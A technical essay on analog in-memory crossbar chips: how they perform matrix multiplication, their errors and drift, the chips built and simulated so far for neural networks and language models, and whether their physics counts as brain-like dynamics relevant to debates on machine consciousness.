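# Analog in-memory crossbars: static matrix arithmetic and the question of brain-like dynamics

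## Crossbar chips and why they enter debates about consciousness

An analog in-memory crossbar is a circuit that multiplies a list of numbers by a table of numbers. It is a grid of row wires and column wires with a small programmable resistor at every crossing. The resistors hold the table, voltages on the rows carry the list, and the currents that flow out of the columns give the answer. Running an artificial neural network consists mostly of multiplications like this one, so chip designers build crossbars in the hope of spending less energy on them than a GPU does. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of digital chip on which most AI runs today.)

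Designers and journalists tend to call these chips "analog" and "brain-inspired", and both terms also matter in the debate about whether a machine could be conscious. Together they suggest an inference: since brains are analog, and this chip is also analog and its designers modeled it on the brain, it is closer to being conscious than a GPU running the same network.

People seldom state this inference in full, but its parts are easy to find. Uko (2026), in *Brain-like synapse chip computes at 'lightning speed', dissolves in mins*, applied the label "brain-like" to a flexible ten-by-ten array of artificial synapses. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, compared a memory-array chip with a GPU. The team built that chip to model brain structures in real time, so it has a better claim to the label than most. IBM Research introduces its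 "analog AI" as borrowing key features from biological brains. The overview *Neuromorphic Computing* (2025) lists analog operation among the properties of the brain that neuromorphic chips, meaning chips modelled on nervous systems, are supposed to reproduce.

Analog and brain-like chips enter debates about consciousness largely through arguments that digital AI is a poor candidate for it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), argues that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on the present course but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like. In a later essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth allows that analogue or neuromorphic machines might be able to do what standard digital computers cannot. The philosophers Arvan and Maley, in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness* (2022), argue that digital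 AI may be incapable of coherent experience if panpsychism is true, meaning that consciousness or some precursor of it is a basic feature of matter. In that case, they say, the right kind of analog machines may be the only artificial candidates left. Some participants in the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought neuromorphic systems were especially promising because they could replicate functions that ordinary software arguably only simulates. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told GeekWire in 2019 that it will not feel like anything to be today's computers, but left the question open for future machines with brain-like wiring. Koch's example was IBM's TrueNorth, which is a digital chip.

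Tomer Fekete compared real neurons with a digital simulation of them and concluded that, if machines can be conscious at all, they will have to be time-continuous, open, analog dynamical systems. A crossbar is analog in at least one sense of the word, but that doesn't settle whether it is time-continuous or dynamical, which depends on its circuits.

### What is on the chip, and why anyone builds it

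A crossbar computes using conductance, which is how easily a device passes current (the inverse of resistance). Each device passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage across it, and currents that meet on the same wire add up. A column of devices therefore turns a set of voltages into a weighted sum, with the conductances as weights, without using an arithmetic unit.

Those conductances have to be adjustable, so the usual choice is a memristor, a resistor whose conductance depends on the voltage or current it has received. Many types keep their setting when the power goes off. Memristors are attractive because one component does both the processing and the storage, as *Toward a Theoretical Roadmap for Organic Memristive Materials* (2025) points out. IBM Research uses a version called phase-change memory, in which an electrical pulse shifts a small amount of material towards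 its crystalline form, which conducts well, or its amorphous form, which conducts badly. The device can also be set to conductances in between.

Despite their name, memristors in an ordinary crossbar accelerator mostly don't store new information during computation. A device's history matters when an engineer programs it. After that, the chip reads it with voltages too small to change its setting, so it behaves like a plain resistor, apart from a small, unwanted drift in conductance over time. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (2025) calls memristors artificial analogs of biological neurons, but in a crossbar each one represents a single connection between neurons.

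A good deal of digital circuitry surrounds the grid. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each incoming number into a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns each outgoing signal back into a number. An IBM Research chip announced some years ago has 64 crossbars of 256 rows by 256 columns, each with its own converters and a small digital unit for the steps the grid cannot do. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes an "ADC wall", where conversion takes more energy and chip area than the analog computation it serves.

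Crossbars are worth the trouble because they reduce memory traffic. A conventional computer stores its numbers in one place and does its arithmetic in another. A table of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns, a common size in language models, has about 16.8 million entries, and a GPU has to fetch them all to multiply a single list by the table. It can handle many lists per fetch, but the fetching still takes time and energy, often more than the multiplying. The same table would fill 256 crossbars of IBM's size, and its entries would stay there during the arithmetic. Designers want to reduce the energy and cost of running trained models. Training happens rarely, while a popular model answers queries all day, and Ulmann and colleagues report that this everyday running can account for more than 90% of total energy and cost at scale.

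The motive for crossbars is therefore economic, but they do resemble brains in one way. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, stores a connection strength and applies it in the same place. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) describes biological neural computation as in-memory computing, with no bottleneck between memory and processor. But this resemblance concerns where the numbers are stored. A chip could share that feature with a brain and have nothing in it that unfolds over time as brain activity does.

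### Layers, transformers and loops

The numbers in the table are the weights of a neural network, which training has fixed in advance. A network consists of layers, and a basic layer does this:

y = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs and W the table of weights. Multiplying the two (a matrix-vector multiplication, or MVM) gives one weighted sum per output. The layer then adds constants b, called biases, and applies a simple activation function f to each result to give the outputs y. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 2 and 3, and one output, with weights 0.5 and −0.2 and a bias of 0.1. The sum is 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. A common choice of f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 0.5. In a crossbar chip, the grid computes Wx, and digital circuits typically do most of the rest.

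The language models behind chatbots use a more elaborate unit, the transformer layer. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers. The layer first lets tokens draw on one another, a step called attention. It multiplies each token's list by three stored tables to get three new lists, called the query, key and value. It compares each token's query with its own key and those of earlier tokens, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Then it sends each token separately through two more multiplications by stored tables, with an activation function in between. Crossbars suit the multiplications by stored tables but are much less suited to comparing queries with keys, because both are new for every text and the devices would have to be rewritten repeatedly.

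A network is feedforward if signals run from input to output without looping back. It is recurrent if some of what it produces at one step returns as input to the next. A transformer is feedforward in each pass through its layers. A chatbot then appends the new token to the text and runs the transformer again. This creates a kind of loop through the stored text and stored intermediate results.

The distinction matters to debates about consciousness because some theorists consider loops very important. Proponents of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, deny that feedforward networks can be conscious, as *What does panpsychism entail about AI consciousness?* notes. They also deny that digital computers can be conscious. A recurrent network need not run on a recurrent circuit, though the two are easy to confuse. An engineer can run a recurrent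 network on a crossbar by having a digital controller save each output in memory and supply it as input at the next step. The loop is then in the network diagram and the controller's schedule, but not in the grid's wiring.

### A resistor and a leaky capacitor

The layer above would turn 2 and 3 into 0.5 regardless of what numbers it had processed earlier. It is a static map, meaning that its output depends only on the present input and the stored weights. A resistor is the simplest physical case. When 1 volt is applied across a 1-megohm resistor, 1 microamp flows, whether the voltage a second ago was zero or five volts.

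A capacitor is different, because it stores charge. Charge a 1-microfarad capacitor to 1 volt and let it leak through that same resistor, and after one second about 0.37 volts remain, after two seconds about 0.14. Now put beside it an identical capacitor that nobody charged. The two have the same input at this moment (none), yet they show different voltages, and they will go on differing for a while. The voltage now depends on the voltage before. A quantity like this, which carries the effect of the past into the next moment, is a state variable, and a system of state variables with a rule for how they change is a dynamical system. The rule for the capacitor is

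dV/dt = −V/RC

where V is the voltage, R the resistance and C the capacitance. The rate of fall is always in proportion to what is left.

Ulmann and colleagues open with the same equation in general form, dx/dt = −λx, and solve it two ways. A traditional analog computer solves it with an integrator, an element that accumulates its input over time, with its output wired back to its input. They note that integrators are the only elements in such a machine whose behavior depends on time. Their digital version is a few lines of code that repeatedly subtract one hundredth of the current value. After a hundred rounds, the result is 0.366, compared with the exact answer of 0.368.

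The capacitor and the program give nearly the same numbers but produce them differently. In the capacitor, the fall in voltage is charge draining away at a rate set by the components. Intrinsic dynamics are changes over time, like this one, that come from the circuit's own physics and do part of the computing. The program's steps come from a controller, and pausing the computer for an hour between two of them would not change the answer. Seth uses this contrast in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* to argue that only the sequence matters for an algorithm, while brains, which exist in continuous physical time, are in Seth's view a different kind of thing.

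A crossbar is harder to classify than its label suggests. Its resistors suggest a static map, but every real wire has a little capacitance, so the voltages in any physical grid take a short time to settle. The classification depends on whether this settling does any of the computing. Crossbars also differ in their wiring. Ulmann and colleagues also describe grids whose outputs return to their inputs through amplifiers. In these grids, all the voltages evolve together until they reach the solution of an equation, so the settling performs the computation.

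### What consciousness might depend on

In this debate, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, but not a stone. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) distinguish consciousness from the ability to use information in reasoning and report, which AI may already have to some degree. Speed and accuracy on a benchmark are therefore not evidence for or against consciousness.

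Computational functionalism is the view that the right computational organization is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. The usual version makes hardware almost irrelevant. But Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* that someone could accept that the mind is computation and still hold that the computation has to be analog. They classify fourteen challenges to digital consciousness, one of which is the claim that analog processing is necessary.

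Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on biological features of living systems or nervous systems. John Searle coined the name for the idea that conscious states are higher-level properties of neurobiological states. Seth uses it for the claim that only living things, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. Other versions focus more on the physical activity of nervous systems than on life itself. Peter Godfrey-Smith, for example, is interested in electrical fields and fine timing.

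Jaan Aru and colleagues seek a position between the two camps. In their summary, which Neuroscience News published as *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*, they describe the brain as a hybrid, rather than merely an analog machine, in which discrete spikes and continuous chemical and electrical processes keep reshaping one another. Arvan and Maley, whose argument depends more on the word "analog", also claim only that brains are at least partly analog. The inference's first premise, that brains are analog, is therefore less precise than it sounds. Its other premise is about a chip that most people in the debate have never had reason to examine. The remaining questions are what a crossbar physically does between the arrival of the voltages and the converters' reading of the result, and on which views of consciousness that would matter.

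## Circuit analysis: what a crossbar computes and where time drops out

The multiplying and adding in a crossbar come from two laws of circuit theory. Ohm's law, I = GV, multiplies each device's conductance G by the voltage V across it. Kirchhoff's current law does the adding, because charge can't pile up where devices meet on a wire. With i numbering the rows and j the columns,

Iⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ Vᵢ

This equation does not contain t, so it describes a static map. A real crossbar also has wires that store charge and devices valued for their ability to change, so whether the crossbar itself is static depends on whether either of these affects its output.

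### A worked example

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The weights are 2 and −1 for the first output, and 0.5 and 1 for the second:

W = [[2, −1], [0.5, 1]]

For the input (2, 1), the answers should be 2×2 − 1×1 = 3 and 0.5×2 + 1×1 = 2. In the circuit, 10 microsiemens (µS) of conductance represents one unit of weight, and 0.1 volts represents one unit of input. (A microsiemens is the conductance of a 1-megohm resistor.) One unit of weight times one unit of input then gives a current of 1 microamp. For this input, the two rows carry 0.2 V and 0.1 V.

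A single resistor can't represent the −1 directly, because no resistor has a negative conductance. Designers commonly give every weight two devices, one on a "plus" column and one on a "minus" column, and subtract the second column's current from the first's.

| Column | Device on row 1 (0.2 V) | Device on row 2 (0.1 V) | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1, plus | 20 µS | 0 | 4 µA |
| Output 1, minus | 0 | 10 µS | 1 µA |
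| Output 2, plus | 5 µS | 10 µS | 2 µA |
| Output 2, minus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences are 3 µA and 2 µA, as expected. This assumes that the full row voltage falls across each device, which requires an amplifier to hold every column at 0 V.

The zeros in the table are a simplification, since real devices never quite switch off. Tatidis, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform*, modelled a memory cell whose conductance runs from 0.25 to 25 µS. With cells like that, a designer could set the pair for the weight 2 to 20.25 and 0.25 µS, and the unwanted quarter would cancel in the subtraction. (Their crossbar has nothing to do with neural networks, incidentally. It computes Fourier transforms for 5G radio, and the circuit analysis is the same.)

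The alternative is to add a constant to every weight so that none is negative. Adding 1 gives [[3, 0], [1.5, 2]], and the two columns carry 6 and 5 µA. One extra column, with 10 µS at both crossings, carries 3 µA, and subtracting that from each gives 3 and 2 µA again. This needs fewer devices. However, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) point out in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* that an error in the reference column can spoil every output at once.

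### From numbers to currents and back

The rest of the chip works with digital numbers, so the inputs to every operation pass through a DAC and the outputs through an ADC. The obvious DAC sets the height of the voltage, as in the example, but designers often keep the height fixed and vary another property of the input signal.

The inputs can be encoded as pulse durations. Suppose both rows receive 0.1 V, the first for 2 nanoseconds and the second for 1 nanosecond, and the total charge from each column is measured. The plus column of output 1 delivers 2 µA for 2 ns, or 4 femtocoulombs. The minus column delivers 1 femtocoulomb, so the difference is 3 femtocoulombs.

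Another option, which Tatidis and colleagues use, is to feed in one binary digit at a time. In binary, 2 is 10 and 1 is 01. The first read applies the leading digits, (1, 0), and gives (2, 0.5). The second applies the trailing digits, (0, 1), and gives (−1, 1). A digital circuit doubles the first result and adds the second, which makes (3, 2). A digital register, not the grid, stores the first result during the second read. The grid would give the same results if the reads were done in the opposite order or a week apart.

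*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes an IBM chip with 64 crossbars that converts each 8-bit input into a pulse of corresponding length. The phase-change devices, four to a weight, turn the pulses into currents. Each output line has its own ADC, in which the current sets the speed of an oscillator. Counting the oscillator's cycles over the read gives a number proportional to the charge. The result is two 12-bit counts, one for positive and one for negative current.

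Everything after that is digital. A processing unit converts the counts to floating-point numbers and corrects for that ADC's individual errors. It applies the layer's scale factor, adds any contributions from other crossbars, and sets negative results to zero if the network requires it. Then it rounds the result to 8 bits and sends it on.

The chip's peak speed is 63.1 trillion operations a second. In one read, all 64 crossbars together perform about 8.4 million operations (65,536 weights each, with one multiplication and one addition per weight), so a read takes about 133 ns. The more accurate mode, which Le Gallo and colleagues used for their experiments, takes roughly four times as long.

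Even the addition is only partly analog in a large network. A wide layer has to be split over several crossbars, and an ADC converts each crossbar's partial result before digital logic adds the results together. For the 4,096 by 4,096 table mentioned earlier, on crossbars of IBM's size, every output is the digital sum of 16 readings.

### What the errors look like

With its imperfections included, the operation is

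y = Q((W + ΔW)x + noise)

The input x is already slightly off because the DAC has a limited number of levels. ΔW is the difference between the intended weights and the weights the devices actually hold. If the 20 µS device in the example comes out at 19 µS, its weight is 1.9 and the first output drops from 3 to 2.8. Karfakis and Gupta write the weight error as ΔW = sΔG, where s converts conductance into weight for the whole crossbar. One unusually large weight increases s for all the others, because they all have to fit into the same conductance range. The same 1 µS error then causes a larger weight error.

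The noise term covers whatever differs between two reads of the same weights with the same input. Q is the ADC, which rounds and clips. A 4-bit ADC that covers 0 to 4.5 µA has 16 levels spaced 0.3 µA apart, so it rounds 2.8 µA to 2.7 µA and clips anything above 4.5 µA to 4.5 µA.

*ROMER* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fits a formula of this kind to measurements from a real chip. In the formula, each weight is off by a random percentage, and the ADC adds an error equally likely to take any value up to half a step in either direction. No term depends on earlier inputs.

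These errors can greatly reduce accuracy. Karfakis and Gupta simulated an image classifier on resistive memory, a type of memristor, with 6-bit ADCs. A day after programming, its accuracy had fallen from 84.5% to 37.4%. They restored it to 82.9% without retraining, mostly by storing a rotated version of the weight matrix that has no outlying values, then reversing the rotation digitally at the output. That is, Wx = Rᵀ(RW)x, where R is the rotation and Rᵀ reverses it. This method relies on the crossbar behaving like a matrix. If its response depended on earlier inputs, a fixed Rᵀ would not generally reverse the rotation.

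Moureaux, Lopes Temporao and Abreu Araujo (2026), in *Multibit neural inference in a N-ary crossbar architecture*, simulated a much cruder device, a four-by-four grid with four levels per cell. Its accuracy on handwritten digits was 93.56%, compared with 97.56% in software. They attribute the loss to rounding the weights to four levels. They also found that random errors in individual cells did less harm than errors shared by all the cells, because random errors partly average out along a wire. The grid was so small that the first layer took 6,272 separate multiplications. These could run in any order because they only produce partial sums for a digital adder.

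### Doesn't every circuit have dynamics?

The equation I = GV describes a circuit whose voltages have settled. Voltages on real wires take time to settle, and until they do, the currents also depend on earlier voltages.

This is correct, so the question is how long it lasts. Take 1 kilohm for the resistance of a wire and its driver, and 0.1 picofarads for the capacitance. (These values are only illustrative.) Their product, the time constant RC, is 0.1 ns, and the voltage follows

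V(t) = V_final + (V_start − V_final) e^(−t/RC)

An 8-bit ADC divides its range into 256 steps, so a leftover error below half a step, or 1/512 of the range, is smaller than the ADC's rounding error. The natural logarithm of 512 is about 6.2, so settling to that level takes about 6.2 time constants, or 0.62 ns.

Published read times are much longer than the illustrative time constant. In one design that Tatidis and colleagues simulated, the full operation took about 154 ns, of which the array took about 1 ns and the ADC 151 ns. IBM's 133 ns read lasts more than 1,300 of the illustrative time constants.

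Suppose a row wire has to reach 0.2 V, starting from either 0 V or 0.5 V. After 0.1 ns, the two cases still differ by 0.18 V. After 1 ns, they differ by 23 microvolts, or about 14 electrons' worth of charge. By the end of a 133 ns read, the formula gives a difference far smaller than one electron could make. The starting voltage stops mattering because V_final depends only on the present input and the conductances. A network of ordinary resistors has one resting state for each input, and it reaches that state from any starting point. Some circuits have several resting states, but they need feedback. The memory cell in a digital chip, for example, has two, and its past determines which one it is in. An open-loop crossbar has no such feedback because its outputs go to converters and not back into the grid through analog wiring.

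With duration-coded inputs, the measurement includes the settling, but the total is the same because the capacitance releases after each pulse the charge it held back at the start. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) includes a simulated read of an eight-by-eight crossbar with such inputs. All eight rows start at 0.1 V and switch off one by one, 20 ns apart. The output starts at about 78 millivolts, steps down each time a row switches off, and reaches zero with the last row at 160 ns. The remaining 40 ns of the read window are empty.

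In a closed-loop crossbar, where outputs return to the inputs through analog circuits, the settling can fairly be described as the computation itself, since the voltages adjust to one another until Kirchhoff's law holds everywhere. In an open-loop crossbar with perfect wires, no such adjustment is needed, because each device's current depends only on its own row voltage and conductance.

Real wires, though, have some resistance, so the current that one device draws lowers the voltage that reaches the next. The crossings therefore affect one another, which gives the crossbar a little collective behavior. Engineers call this effect IR drop and regard it as a fault they would like to eliminate. When Tatidis and colleagues increased the number of devices per column from 64 to 1,024, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by more than 20 decibels, a factor of 100 in power. They recommend cutting the grid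 into smaller tiles.

Digital chips also have transients. The voltages in a GPU's transistors take time to settle, and the clock is slow enough to let them. If settling were enough to make a crossbar a dynamical system in the sense that matters for consciousness, it would be enough for a GPU as well, and the two would not differ in this respect.

### Memristors during inference

The memristor itself is a better reason to think of crossbars as dynamic, because by definition it has an internal state that changes. The engineer Leon Chua proposed the device as a theoretical possibility. Heidema, van Waarde and Besselink (2024), in *Learning in Memristive Electrical Circuits*, describe it with two equations:

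dφ/dt = V

I = G(φ)V

The first equation makes φ (the flux) a running total, or integral, of the voltage applied so far, so 1 volt for 2 seconds adds 2 units. The second is Ohm's law with a conductance that depends on φ. When there is no voltage, φ stays constant, which is why the device can store a weight. An ideal memristor therefore has an internal state variable, φ.

Taken literally, though, these equations make the device hard to read, because any voltage that measures the conductance also changes it. Heidema and colleagues avoid this problem with a balanced pulse of −1 volt for a time τ, +1 volt for 2τ, and −1 volt for τ again. The voltage integrates to zero over the whole pulse, so φ ends where it began. It also passes through its starting value halfway through the positive part, when the circuit takes its measurement. They prove that this procedure recovers the conductance of every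 device in a crossbar and returns each device to its original state.

Accelerators generally rely on a threshold instead. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) uses one equation for the current through a device and another for the change in its state. The second equation has a threshold, so a small enough voltage produces a current without changing the state. In phase-change memory, the threshold is thermal. IBM programs its devices with pulses of 125 to 700 µA, which are strong enough to melt or crystallize the material. The chip checks a device after each pulse by reading it at 0.2 V, which produces a current of only 4 µA in a 20 µS device.

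All deliberate changes of state happen during programming, before the chip runs. Le Gallo and colleagues send a pulse, read the device and adjust the next pulse, repeating this up to 30 times per device. The chip then runs with the resulting weights.

### Drift and noise

The devices don't hold perfectly still afterwards. In phase-change memory, conductance falls with time according to

G(t) = G(t₀) (t/t₀)^(−ν)

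where t₀ is some moment after programming and ν is the drift coefficient. IBM researchers recently built cells with a median ν of 0.006, as Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) report in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*. At that rate, a device loses 1.4% of its conductance between one second and ten seconds after programming, another 1.4% by a hundred seconds, and 6.6% in total by the end of the first day. This is unusually good. If ν were 0.1, the loss after a day would be 68%.

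Resistive memory drifts as well. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA+*, simulated the effect of drift on a small image classifier with 100 categories. Accuracy fell from 69% to 35% after a day and 19% after a month. They also checked for drift in real hardware by measuring 200 devices at each of eight conductance levels one week after programming.

Drift is intrinsic in that it comes from the physics of the device and would continue if the controller did nothing. But it is far slower than the computation. A day after programming, a phase-change device with ν = 0.006 changes by about one part in a hundred trillion during a 133 ns read. Designers also try to cancel drift. On phase-change chips, they typically multiply the outputs by a factor that corrects for the average loss but not for differences between devices. Dong and colleagues train a series of small digital corrections, one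 for each stage of ageing, and the chip uses a timer to select which one to load. With these corrections, their classifier still scored 67% after ten simulated years.

Read noise, a flicker in the conductance around its value, is faster than drift. In phase-change devices the slow flickers tend to be larger than the quick ones, so the noise at one moment is correlated with the noise a moment earlier, but it carries no information about the network's inputs. Longer reads average the noise out, and by the formula that Tatidis and colleagues use, halving it takes a read four times as long. Syed and colleagues reduced the noise at its source. Together with the lower drift, this gave their crossbar a precision of just over 5 bits, compared with the 3 or 4 they consider typical.

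Some experimental circuits use drift on purpose. But in an inference accelerator, a device with no drift or noise would be strictly better, because the network would compute what its designers intended.

### The missing integrator

Traditional analog computers compute with time only because they have integrators. Ulmann and colleagues explain that an integrator has three modes, which set its starting value, let it accumulate its input, and freeze it so that the operator can read it.

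They also describe LUCIDAC, a small modern machine whose integrators and multipliers put out voltages. These voltages pass through 32 adjustable coefficients, which scale them and turn them into currents. Currents that share a wire add up, and the sums go back to the inputs of the integrators and multipliers, closing the loop. The coefficients and shared wires do the same job as a crossbar, so an open-loop crossbar is like this part of the machine without the integrators, multipliers and feedback.

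The weights from the worked example show how much difference this makes. Give the open-loop crossbar the input (2, 1) and it returns (3, 2), today and tomorrow. Now connect the same table in a loop with two integrators, so that its outputs set the rates at which its inputs change:

dx/dt = Wx

The table of weights is the same as before, but here (2, 1) is the starting point and (3, 2) gives the rates at which the two voltages begin to change. Those rates change as the voltages do, and with these weights the voltages grow faster and faster until the amplifiers reach their limits. The voltages at any moment depend on where they started and how long the circuit has been running.

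### A test for any chip

This suggests three questions about any chip described as dynamic or brain-like. What is the state variable? What past information does it hold, and for how long? Does its evolution over time perform any of the computation?

In LUCIDAC, the state variables are the integrators' outputs, which hold the solution so far until someone resets them, and their evolution is the computation. In an open-loop crossbar, the charge on the wires retains the previous input for about a nanosecond and the conductances keep their programmed values for years, but the computation is not the evolution of either one.

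The ADC on IBM's chip is harder to classify. Its count of oscillator cycles is a state variable that grows as charge arrives. This growth does some of the computing because it gives longer pulses more weight, so the ADC strictly passes the test. But the count resets to zero for each read, and a GPU also keeps a running total while it adds up a row of products, so the count does little to distinguish the chip from a GPU.

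Recurrent networks also need care, because their outputs depend on earlier inputs. IBM's chip can run one kind, but it stores the network's memory, a list of numbers, in the registers of a digital unit in the middle of the chip, and the list changes when the controller starts the next step.

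## Chips that have been built: which networks they run and which steps are analog

IBM's 64-core phase-change chip, presented in 2023, uses its crossbars only to multiply by stored weights and does the rest with digital circuits. Most later designs have kept this division of work. In IBM Research's tests on the working hardware, the chip correctly classified 92.81% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. IBM also reported a throughput per square millimetre more than 15 times that of earlier multi-core chips with resistive memory, at about the same energy efficiency.

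CIFAR-10 is now an easy test. Another IBM chip of the same period has 34 larger crossbars, and IBM used it to run RNN-T, a speech-transcription network with 45 million weights. According to *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, this took more than 140 million phase-change devices across five chips. The chips can apply a simple activation function in analog form, but they have no digital cores or working memory, so an external computer did the remaining steps.

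IBM researchers later fitted ALBERT, a small transformer with 7.1 million distinct weights, onto a single chip, using about four devices for each weight. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* reports that the chip's average accuracy on seven language tasks was 1.8% below that of the digital version. Tuning the weights in advance to suit the hardware raised accuracy by 4.4%. Drift lowered it by about 5% over 30 days, and recalibration reduced that loss to less than 1%.

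ALBERT's twelve layers share the same weights, so each layer's output goes back into the same crossbars as the input to the next. This loop runs through the rest of the system, not through analog wiring as in a closed-loop crossbar, because a transformer layer includes steps that use no stored weights, and the numbers have to leave the crossbars for those steps.

### Larger language models, in simulation

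A language model with eight billion weights, which is small by current standards, is more than a thousand times the size of ALBERT. Research on running such models on crossbars relies heavily on simulation, in which researchers run the network on GPUs and add the errors they expect from analog hardware. The accuracy a paper reports for an "analog" language model therefore often comes from a digital computer.

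In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) retrained Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B to tolerate analog errors. Each time a model processed text during retraining, they added fresh random noise to its weights, typically 2% or 3% of the largest weight in the column. The original model generated the training text, and the retrained model had to match the original's predictions. They found that 20 billion tokens were enough, less than 1% of what the original training had used. Under realistic hardware noise, the retrained models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights. They also report that the retrained models run well on low-precision digital chips.

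A method that takes less computation is to leave the main weights unchanged and train small extra tables, called low-rank adapters, to compensate for the errors. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. The digital model scored 78.91%, and the version with simulated phase-change errors scored 76.21%.

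Mixture-of-experts models suit crossbars well. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. On a GPU, the experts' weights have to move in and out of memory, while a crossbar can keep an idle expert's weights in place without penalty. Zhou and colleagues, whose noise formula comes from measurements of a real chip, found that noise interferes with the routing, so that a few experts received most of the tokens and many others received almost none.

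Zhou and colleagues measured the damage in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The perplexity of a model called OLMoE rose from 10.48 to 11.45 with the chip at 25°C, and to 13.13 at 80°C. They then overwrote the least-used experts with second copies of the busiest ones, averaged the copies' outputs, and narrowed the spread of the router's scores. Together, these changes lowered perplexity to 10.82 at 25°C and 11.43 at 80°C without retraining.

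*MXFormer* (Karfakis, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents an accelerator for transformers that classify images. The accelerator stores its weights in charge-trap transistors, which hold charge in their insulating layer and so keep their settings when the power is off. The transistors exist, but the accelerator is a design study. Its projected speed is 41,269 images a second on one chip, with an accuracy loss of at most 1%.

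### One transformer block, step by step

A transformer block is one layer in the sense used earlier, with attention followed by two large multiplications. Two other steps keep the numbers manageable. Normalization rescales each token's list of values to a standard average and spread. Residual addition adds a stage's input to its output, so the stage only has to compute a correction to its input.

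Most designs use crossbars for multiplications by a matrix that training has fixed, and digital circuits for every other step, including attention. Karfakis and Qiao's team considers attention infeasible in crossbars like theirs, whose weights are meant to stay unchanged.

Two other groups do put attention into analog arrays, but only in proposed designs. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems*, simulated arrays that store most of the keys and values as conductances. Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025), in *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, designed a circuit that stores keys and values as charge on capacitors. The table compares all four designs. A dash means the design doesn't specify the step.

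| Step | Büchel and colleagues | Karfakis and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Leroux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projections to query, key and value | Analog | Analog | Analog | – |
| Attention scores (query times keys) | Digital | Digital | Analog for most tokens | Analog |
| Softmax (turning scores into shares) | Digital | Digital | Digital | Analog substitute |
| Weighted sum of values | Digital | Digital | Analog for most tokens | Analog, with digital addition of partial sums |
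| Output projection | Analog | Analog | – | – |
| Feedforward multiplications | Analog | Analog | – | – |
| Activation function between them | Digital | Digital | – | – |
| Normalization | Digital | Digital | – | – |
| Residual addition | Digital | Digital | – | – |

The analog steps are few, but they can make up most of the arithmetic. An image transformer might cut a picture into 196 patches, add one extra token, and represent each token by 768 numbers. Each block then needs about 7.1 million multiplications per token for the stored tables and only 0.3 million for attention, so crossbars could do about 96% of the multiplying. Attention's share grows with the length of the input, though, because each token is compared with all the others. At this width, attention needs more multiplications than the stored tables beyond about 4,600 tokens, which is short for a chatbot's working text. This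 is one reason Karfakis and Qiao's team confined the design to short inputs.

### Training towards the digital result

Noise-aware training aims to make the analog part behave like a noise-free network. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2027) starts with two copies of the same trained network. The teacher copy is frozen and free of noise, while the student copy has simulated hardware noise in its weights. Training adjusts the student to classify pictures correctly, give probabilities close to the teacher's, and distribute its attention over the picture as the teacher does.

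The test used a small image transformer and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, so guessing would score 1%. At the second-highest noise level tested, an untreated network got 10.06% of the pictures right. Ordinary noise-aware training, which only rewards correct answers, raised this to 71.52%, and adding the attention target raised it to 77.01%. At the highest level, the three figures were 2.09%, 58.86% and 66.05%.

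The attention target is there because, after ordinary training, some networks gave the right answer with high confidence while attending to very different parts of the picture than the noise-free version did. Yao and colleagues treat this as a fault, even though accuracy alone doesn't reveal it. They found that the average deviation in attention closely tracked the loss of accuracy across noise levels, with a correlation of 0.96.

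In this training, the digital network is the standard, and any difference the analog physics makes counts as an error. Büchel's team likewise used the original model's predictions as the target. The training removes as much of the hardware's influence on the result as it can, so someone who thinks analog hardware adds something relevant to consciousness would have to locate it in a physical process that survives the training.

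### The token loop and the key-value cache

A chatbot doesn't look much like a static map, because it produces an answer over several seconds and every word depends on the words before it. A crossbar chip running a chatbot might therefore be a dynamical system, whatever its resistors do.

The system as a whole has memory. Its state consists of the text so far and the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the system doesn't have to recompute them. Whether changes in this state count as intrinsic dynamics depends on where the state is stored and what causes it to change.

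A digital controller runs the loop. It sends the latest token through the layers, and a program then selects the next token using the last layer's scores. The design that Büchel's team assumed stores the cache as 16-bit digital numbers, which don't change however long the controller waits between steps.
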